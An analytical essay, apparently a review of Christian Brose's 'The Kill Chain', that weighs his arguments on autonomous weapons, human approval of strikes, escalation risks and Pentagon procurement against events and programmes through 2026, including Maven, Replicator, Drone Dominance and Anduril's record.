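The rules were also under revision within days of the interview. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It also required agencies to make sure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, which made Brose's view of suppliers presidential policy. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and allies if it cut testing short or weakened human judgment.

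The Senate Armed Services Committee, whose staff Brose once ran, took a different approach in the draft defence law it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the review process into law, require a way for people to intervene or stop an attack, and make the Pentagon record failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If the law passed in that form, a later administration could not drop the review simply by rewriting a directive, and Brose's confidence in existing rules would have a firmer basis.

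### When approval becomes a formality

Douthat suggested to Brose that a soldier might keep the formal power to approve each strike but in practice never refuse the machine's recommendations. Brose conceded he could "absolutely" imagine lethal autonomous weapons being used that way. He then explained why a declared war zone would make mistakes less likely, but that does not help a soldier who has a few seconds to judge a recommendation.

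It happened with a defensive weapon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in its *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The shootdowns are also a reason not to set the bar too low for defensive weapons, since a machine that protects a base can kill friendly pilots nearby.

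Human approval is a real check only if the person has time, a source of information other than the machine's own summary, and commanders who accept refusals. An army could test this by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations into exercises and counting how many the operators reject. Brose wants to test whether the machine deserves trust, but his formula doesn't include a test of whether people can still notice when it does not, which matters just as much.

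### Maven and the school at Minab

American forces used this kind of arrangement on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

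That is about one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen and reviewed many targets before the war. If each target took 25 minutes of one officer's time, about 17 officers working around the clock could have handled them all. Careful review was therefore possible at this pace, though the pace doesn't show that any took place.

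One American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

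The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target or an officer had put it on a list earlier. It also does not know who approved the strike, how old the imagery was, or what happened to the warnings. Without those facts, nobody can fairly say whether Minab was a machine's error.

The accounts are compatible. If the file wrongly showed a military building, an officer working by hand might have made the same mistake, but a faster process could still have made it worse by leaving less time to check again. Brose's sequence of limits, training, testing and trust might not catch such an error, because software can pass every test and still be given outdated information.

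The directive also may not cover a program that recommends targets to people, because it applies to weapon systems and such a program is arguably not one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system and updating the Pentagon's definition to match. That fits Brose's view that the chain matters more than the platform, and it would also bring much more of what he wants to speed up under review.

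### "Finicky" machines in an unfamiliar war

Brose acknowledged to Douthat that these systems are "by nature very finicky", perceive a new environment differently, and need some retraining when they move. He said that no company's equipment worked perfectly when it arrived in Ukraine, and that whatever did work might fail a week or a month later as the enemy adapted.

His remedy is to test and change systems constantly, but the two compete for time. The directive requires a system to be tested again when the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning. A team that updates its software every week would have to repeat those 300 faultless trials every week or accept that it no longer knows the error rate. The Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing would have less capacity to help, since the 2026 budget request proposed cutting its funds by two-thirds. Nor can a test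 range reproduce a war with China, because China would have kept its best methods of jamming and deception secret.

Brose trusts the military to be careful. He said that military bureaucracies are "inherently conservative" and that operators will not use machines they find unreliable. But his book blames much of America's decline on a procurement system built to avoid risk, and he wants to remove a good part of the caution he relies on here. He also told Douthat that what people will condone changes with their circumstances. The rules are most likely to loosen in a long war that America is losing.

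### Two autonomous forces facing each other

A commander can limit what her own machines do, but not what the enemy's do. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, compare the danger of opposing autonomous forces interacting to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. If two such forces operate close together in a crisis, one may classify a malfunction or a sudden turn as an attack and fire, and the other will fire back before any leader learns what has happened. Neither side can test its software against the other's, because both keep their software secret.

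RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored the problem in a war game set in Asia, with players representing the United States, China and other countries in the region. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines, and the researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. One game is weak evidence, but it bears directly on Brose's hope that robotic forces will prevent a war with China. A machine that closes a kill chain in seconds may help win a battle but may also start one during a standoff that both governments wanted to end.

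Stock exchanges responded to the flash crash with automatic trading pauses, and a military could similarly program its machines to hold fire after an unexpected clash. If only one side pauses, it may lose its machines to the other, so the rule works best when both sides adopt it.

The book gives these risks little space. In *The Strategy Bridge*, White complained that Brose spends only a few paragraphs on ethics, mostly to present remote warfare as more ethical than current warfare. White objected that remote warfare might spread before politics can catch up. A reviewer in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* (2025) wrote that Brose "largely downplayed" misgivings about autonomous weapons, but thought tension with China made his priorities hard to fault.

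### What China and the United States said about human control

Brose told Clark in 2020 that he expected China to hand such decisions to machines far more readily than the United States would, because China's government rests on distrust of its own people. That distrust could also make China more reluctant to do so, since leaders who fear losing control of their officers may also fear losing control of their weapons.

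In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account of the talks, which called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

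These statements weaken the argument that America must delegate more because China certainly will, but they do not refute Brose's forecast, because they describe what the governments promise and not what Chinese commanders will do. Without an agreed minimum for what the person involved must know and be able to stop, both countries could also keep the promise while automating nearly the whole kill chain. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is "involved" in the decision, and so is a captain who draws a box on a map and switches on her drones.

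## Buying the new force: Brose's remedy and what the Pentagon did

Brose thinks the United States already has the money, technology and talent to build the force he wants. In a passage that Hammes quotes, he writes that it lacks the right incentives. The Pentagon's buying system rewards officials for avoiding risk and accounting for costs, and gives them little reason to field anything new quickly. Officials will rarely get into trouble for ordering a slightly better version of a familiar aircraft, but if they choose an untried drone and it fails, they may have to explain the failure to Congress.

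The same system keeps suppliers away. Small companies struggle with the paperwork and slow payments, and big technology firms see little to gain from the work. As a result, according to Hammes's summary of the book, even the F-35 fighter's computers run at 1/800th the speed of the most modern ones. Senior leaders seem unable to do much about it. In his Modern War Institute review, Lynch recalls that the Army's top general publicly attacked the slow process for choosing a new pistol, but his spokesperson then announced that the Army would keep following it.

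### Five percent and an open contest

Brose would reserve 5 percent of the defence budget, almost $40 billion when he wrote, for new kinds of forces. Officials would name specific military problems and put a senior leader in charge of each. Government laboratories, the armed services, established contractors and start-ups could compete to solve them. The Pentagon would hold the contests every year and buy large numbers of whatever most improved the kill chain's speed, accuracy and effectiveness. Hammes thinks this fits how armed forces have historically innovated in peacetime. Lynch notes that Brose's model is the Eisenhower administration, which put exceptional and often difficult people in charge of the first intercontinental missiles and let them choose their industrial partners.

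An invented contest shows how much depends on the wording of the problem. Two companies try to hit mobile missile launchers:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Time from sighting to strike | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hits in ten attempts, if the launcher stays 20 minutes | 8 | 6 |
| Hits in ten attempts, if it stays 10 minutes | 0 | 6 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 million | $200,000 |

If the launchers stay for 20 minutes, A hits more of them, but each hit costs $2.5 million, compared with about $333,000 for B. If they stay for 10 minutes, A's weapons always arrive too late. Whoever sets the assumption about how long an enemy launcher stays put therefore largely decides which system wins. Open contests would make the Pentagon's choices fairer and faster, but they would still depend on a guess about how China will fight.

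Hammes likes the remedy, but objects that Brose offers no way to change the incentives that lead Congress to protect old weapons. Without that, he writes, "no solution can succeed". A 5 percent reserve might survive for a few years because it poses little threat to anyone. It would run into trouble when a winning design needed money for mass production, because the Pentagon would have to take that money from the other 95 percent, which pays for jobs in nearly every state. Cook is more generous, and credits Brose with explaining the political obstacles clearly. But the advice Cook finds in the book is that the armed services must become more politically savvy, which would not change senators' own interests.

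Lynch's objection is about responsibility. He borrows Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a system in which everyone takes part and no one answers for the result. Brose repeatedly calls officials, politicians and contractors decent, hardworking people, and says leaders already have the legal powers they need. Lynch sees sense in working within the system, since reformers who fight a bureaucracy seldom get it to produce anything, but he cannot see why the same people under the same rules would start to behave differently. This is a serious gap, because the plan depends on leaders choosing to run the contests, and nothing happens to those who don't.

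### A second buying system

By 2023 Brose had a more radical answer. "Moneyball Military" blames the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara established in the 1960s. Planners first define what a future weapon must do. Others then fit it into a five-year spending plan, and a third group works out how to buy it. Eight groups of legislators on four committees then have to approve the money. The process can take nearly a decade. Brose accepts this for submarines, which change slowly and have only one customer, but thinks it makes no sense for a drone that will be out of date in two years.

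He would therefore leave ships and fighters in the old process and create a second one for cheap, replaceable systems. The regional commanders who would fight with the equipment would choose it, instead of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments that normally do. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that deals with commercial technology firms, would buy it for them. Companies would have to present working equipment. Several would win fixed-price orders lasting a few years, then face a new open competition. The government would not pay for long development programmes or decades of maintenance, because the military would use the systems up and replace them with better ones.

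This partly answers Hammes. If the new purchases start small and grow, they create companies, commanders and states with a reason to defend them, and Congress can give up old weapons gradually. Older programmes won their protection in much this way. But the states that build today's drones would then defend them against whatever came next, and regular contests would help only if Congress did not protect the losers. Brose's company, Anduril, also hasn't made full use of the method. In AFA's *Manifesting the Future of Air & Space Power* (2025), an interview at the Air & Space Forces Association's conference, he said that spreading production across the states would have been the politically easy choice, but Anduril put its main factory in Ohio because a single site is more efficient.

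In his April 2026 Hoover Institution interview, Brose was kinder to Congress. He said he was "painfully familiar" with members who protect weapons programs for the sake of local jobs, but thought critics put too much blame on that motive. The Pentagon typically asks Congress to scrap an aircraft now for a replacement that will arrive years later, if at all, and members reasonably refuse to give up aircraft that troops are using. If Brose is right, members should let old aircraft go once robotic ones are flying in numbers, but they will probably keep both if local jobs are the real obstacle.

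He also played down process, which he had treated three years earlier as the main problem, and said Washington puts too much faith in better procedures. He argued that change needs senior leaders who will pick particular programmes and "drag them through the system". He wants elected and Senate-confirmed officials to take those risks, which would at least give Lynch somebody to hold responsible.

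### Replicator

The Pentagon had already tried a version of the idea. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat and replace, within 18 to 24 months. She called the plan Replicator and gave it to the DIU. The first official figures for its cost appeared in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024). Brose welcomed the plan but thought the money far too little and wanted tens of billions of dollars.

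By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of drones. Current and former defence officials suggested as much to DefenseScoop (2025), and the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, according to the radio station WTMA (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. T.S. Allen, who ran the project at the DIU until a few months before the deadline, was more positive, telling Maher (2025) that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and that the goal was on track when he left. MeriTalk adds that thousands more were on contract, but Hicks had promised systems in the field.

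Responsible Statecraft summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on what went wrong. Some systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make. A few were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack.

Choosing weapons that existed only on paper broke Brose's rule that companies must first show up with working equipment, so that failure doesn't count against his plan. The software trouble is a bigger problem for him, because his case for many small machines assumes that they can work together, and Replicator got stuck on this. He had also thought the DIU was the office best placed to do the job, but it handed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organisation under Special Operations Command. A second phase, Replicator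 2, had already turned to defences against enemy drones. Supporters told The Washington Times that the programme's real success was to change how the Pentagon buys, but that is much harder to check than a count of drones.

### Larger orders in 2026

The programme closest to Brose's contests is Drone Dominance, which buys small attack drones after trials that the Pentagon calls Gauntlets. Eleven companies made the leaderboard of the first, which ended in March 2026. The Pentagon wanted thousands of drones from them, but *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) found that a lack of parts was delaying deliveries. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners after the second Gauntlet. The contests can evidently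 choose suppliers quickly, but Brose's remedy has less to offer if the bottleneck is the supply of motors and batteries.

Deliveries have grown too. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) carries a Pentagon announcement about equipment for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The Pentagon spent about $782 million on the package in 2026. More than 24,000 of the items were defences against drones. Only about 1,300 were attack drones, and about 100 were robotic boats and submarines. If each attack drone cost $35,000, the price of the LUCAS, together they cost about $45 million, or 6 percent of the total. The Pentagon therefore bought in large numbers, but mostly to protect its troops from other countries' cheap drones.

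Much more money may follow. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous systems. That is close to Brose's 5 percent, which would have been $48 billion of the 2026 budget. But Hegseth wants it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. Reconciliation bills are one-off measures, and Brose's contests need a sum that companies can count on every year.

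### Too much money for the future?

*Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes nearly the opposite argument, that the Pentagon already spends too much on developing future weapons and too little on buying ones it could have soon. Since 2012 the Pentagon's development budget has risen steadily while spending on purchases has hardly moved. Many of the advanced weapons the Third Offset promised in 2014 have yet to arrive, and American forces have become smaller and older in the meantime.

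This complicates Brose's picture of an institution too cautious to try anything new, because the Pentagon has tried plenty of new things, many of which stalled before production. It also suggests that one of his complaints should be read carefully, because the Pentagon can spend little on new weapons in service while spending a great deal on new weapons still in development.

Brose and CNAS agree more about the remedy than this suggests. Like CNAS, Brose wants the Pentagon to judge itself by what it buys rather than by what it spends on research, and CNAS recommends cheap drones and cruise missiles as a stopgap. They differ over what else to buy. CNAS would order more F-15EX fighters, B-21 bombers and ground-launched missiles, because factories already make them or soon could. That case is strong if a war might come within a few years. Brose's alternative looks better over a longer period,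 provided the new factories produce as planned.

CNAS also shares the worry about one-off money. About $89 billion of the $384 billion the Pentagon wanted to invest in 2026 came from a reconciliation law, and CNAS expects programmes that began this way to stall or fail unless they move into the regular budget.

### How much of this came from the book

Military readers mostly liked *The Kill Chain*, including those who found flaws in it. Cook thought it "should be required reading for defense scholars and military officers". Lynch called it remarkably well written and especially valued its account of how Congress works. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the AFA audience that it was "spectacular".

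An airman writes in his blog post *Observations* that General Charles Q. Brown and Chief Master Sergeant JoAnne Bass, the Air Force's top officer and top enlisted member, both highlighted the book soon after their selection in 2020. He was struck that they chose a book so scornful of the existing system. He doesn't cite an official reading list, so this is a second-hand report. The choice would fit Brown's views, since he published a paper called *Accelerate Change or Lose* in August 2020, four months after the book appeared.

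Leaders recommended Brose's book, but that does not show that it produced a programme. Hicks's promise of cheap machines in large numbers closely resembles Brose's argument, but it also resembles several others, some of which Brose lists in a note to his 2023 paper. Hammes had argued for "small, many, smart" weapons in 2014, six years before the book, which may be one reason he reviewed it so sympathetically. Michael Brown and Rear Admiral Lorin Selby had been promoting a "hedge strategy" built on the same kind of system, and when House appropriators told the DIU in 2023 to start buying such systems, they called it a "hedge portfolio". Brose took his formula for dividing work between people and machines from Clark and Patt.

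The war in Ukraine probably persuaded more people than any of these writers did, because officials could watch cheap drones destroy expensive equipment every day. Brose's contribution was to make the case in language that outsiders could follow, with the authority of someone who had run the Senate committee's staff. The repeated contests of Drone Dominance look most like his proposals, though he says he is reviving the way the United States ran its early Cold War missile programmes. Terrill (2026), in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry*, reports that experts see those contests as part of a wider change in how the Pentagon buys technology and cultivates start-ups.

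### What Anduril stands to gain

Brose now works for Anduril, which sells the kind of weapons he recommends. In December 2024, he told a House committee that America needed large numbers of autonomous vehicles and weapons, including bigger ones with longer range. He then added, "This is exactly what Anduril is doing" (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*).

Brose wrote his Aspen Strategy Group paper before he moved to Anduril, so the job did not give him the idea. He was also open with the committee about whom he worked for. The conflict of interest lies in the details of his plan. If companies must develop weapons with their own money before the government buys any, only companies with a lot of money can compete. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, Glickman (2025) quotes Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who had sold an earlier company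 to Facebook for $2 billion, on this point. Luckey said that every defence company founded by a billionaire had been a success, and that he hated living in a country where that was so.

Other parts of the plan could hurt Anduril. Brose told the Hoover Institution that winning a military programme should not be like getting tenure. He told AFA that he hopes for dozens of strong defence companies, and added that saying so was probably not in his interest. His response when the Pentagon reopens a contest that Anduril has won will be a good test of his sincerity.

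By October 2025 the Senate had confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as under secretary of the Army, its second-highest civilian post. Such appointments are not new. Glickman points out that former executives of Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics ran the Air Force and the Navy under George W. Bush. But the Army buys from Anduril, so it matters whether Obadal stays out of decisions about his old firm.

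Glickman charges more broadly that companies like Anduril and Palantir exist mainly to earn quick returns for investors and have little experience of building things. Venture capital needs very fast growth, and for a weapons company the surest source of growth is war, or the fear of it. She cites a representative of one investment fund who said in 2023 that its holdings would rise tenfold "overnight" if fighting broke out in the Pacific. This financial incentive is a reason to check Brose's forecasts of war with China, although they could still be right.

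### Anduril's record so far

Anduril's best answer to Glickman is its robotic fighter, built for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme under a contract it won in 2024. Brose told the Hoover Institution that the aircraft went from design to first flight in 556 days, close to the year and a half he had promised AFA. In April 2026 he said that production was starting at an Ohio factory that had opened on schedule a few months earlier. Anduril plans to build missiles there too, and Brose has praised the Air Force's programme for cheap, mass-produced ones. The fighter's development has been quick for a new combat aircraft, which counts against the claim that such firms can't build hardware. It does not yet show that the aircraft works well in combat or that Anduril can make hundreds of them.

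When AFA asked in September 2025 whether Anduril had delivered at scale, Brose listed several hundred surveillance systems for the Department of Homeland Security and hundreds of counter-drone systems for the military. He compared his critics to people who complained in 1967 that the space programme had not reached the Moon. The comparison is fair for a factory that had not opened yet, but the deliveries he listed were far short of his goal of tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year.

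The failures that Glickman collects are of different kinds. American drones did badly in Ukraine, where Russian jamming defeated many of them and soldiers often preferred cheaper Chinese or Ukrainian models. Most of the manufacturers she names are other companies, so this is better evidence about the American industry than about Anduril. Two of her examples concern Anduril directly:

- In a Pacific exercise, drones from several manufacturers, linked by Anduril's software, sometimes struggled to coordinate once they were out of the operator's sight.
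- An Army memo of September 2025 rated Anduril's prototype battlefield communications network "very high risk", because the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure.

Engineers may well fix both faults, and exercises and prototypes are meant to find such problems. But these faults are in the links between machines, which Brose considers the most important part of the kill chain.

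In June 2026 a rocket motor exploded during a test at Anduril's factory in Mississippi. According to Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, nobody was hurt, and the company confirmed the accident only after the magazine WIRED asked about it. Matt Grimm, Anduril's chief operating officer, replied that every failed test produces data that improves the next design. Brose similarly says that the side that learns fastest will win. They are right about rocket motors, since engineers have always learned from failed ones. But insiders told reporters that the motor programme was already behind schedule, and Anduril, which sells itself mainly on speed, can't explain every delay as learning.
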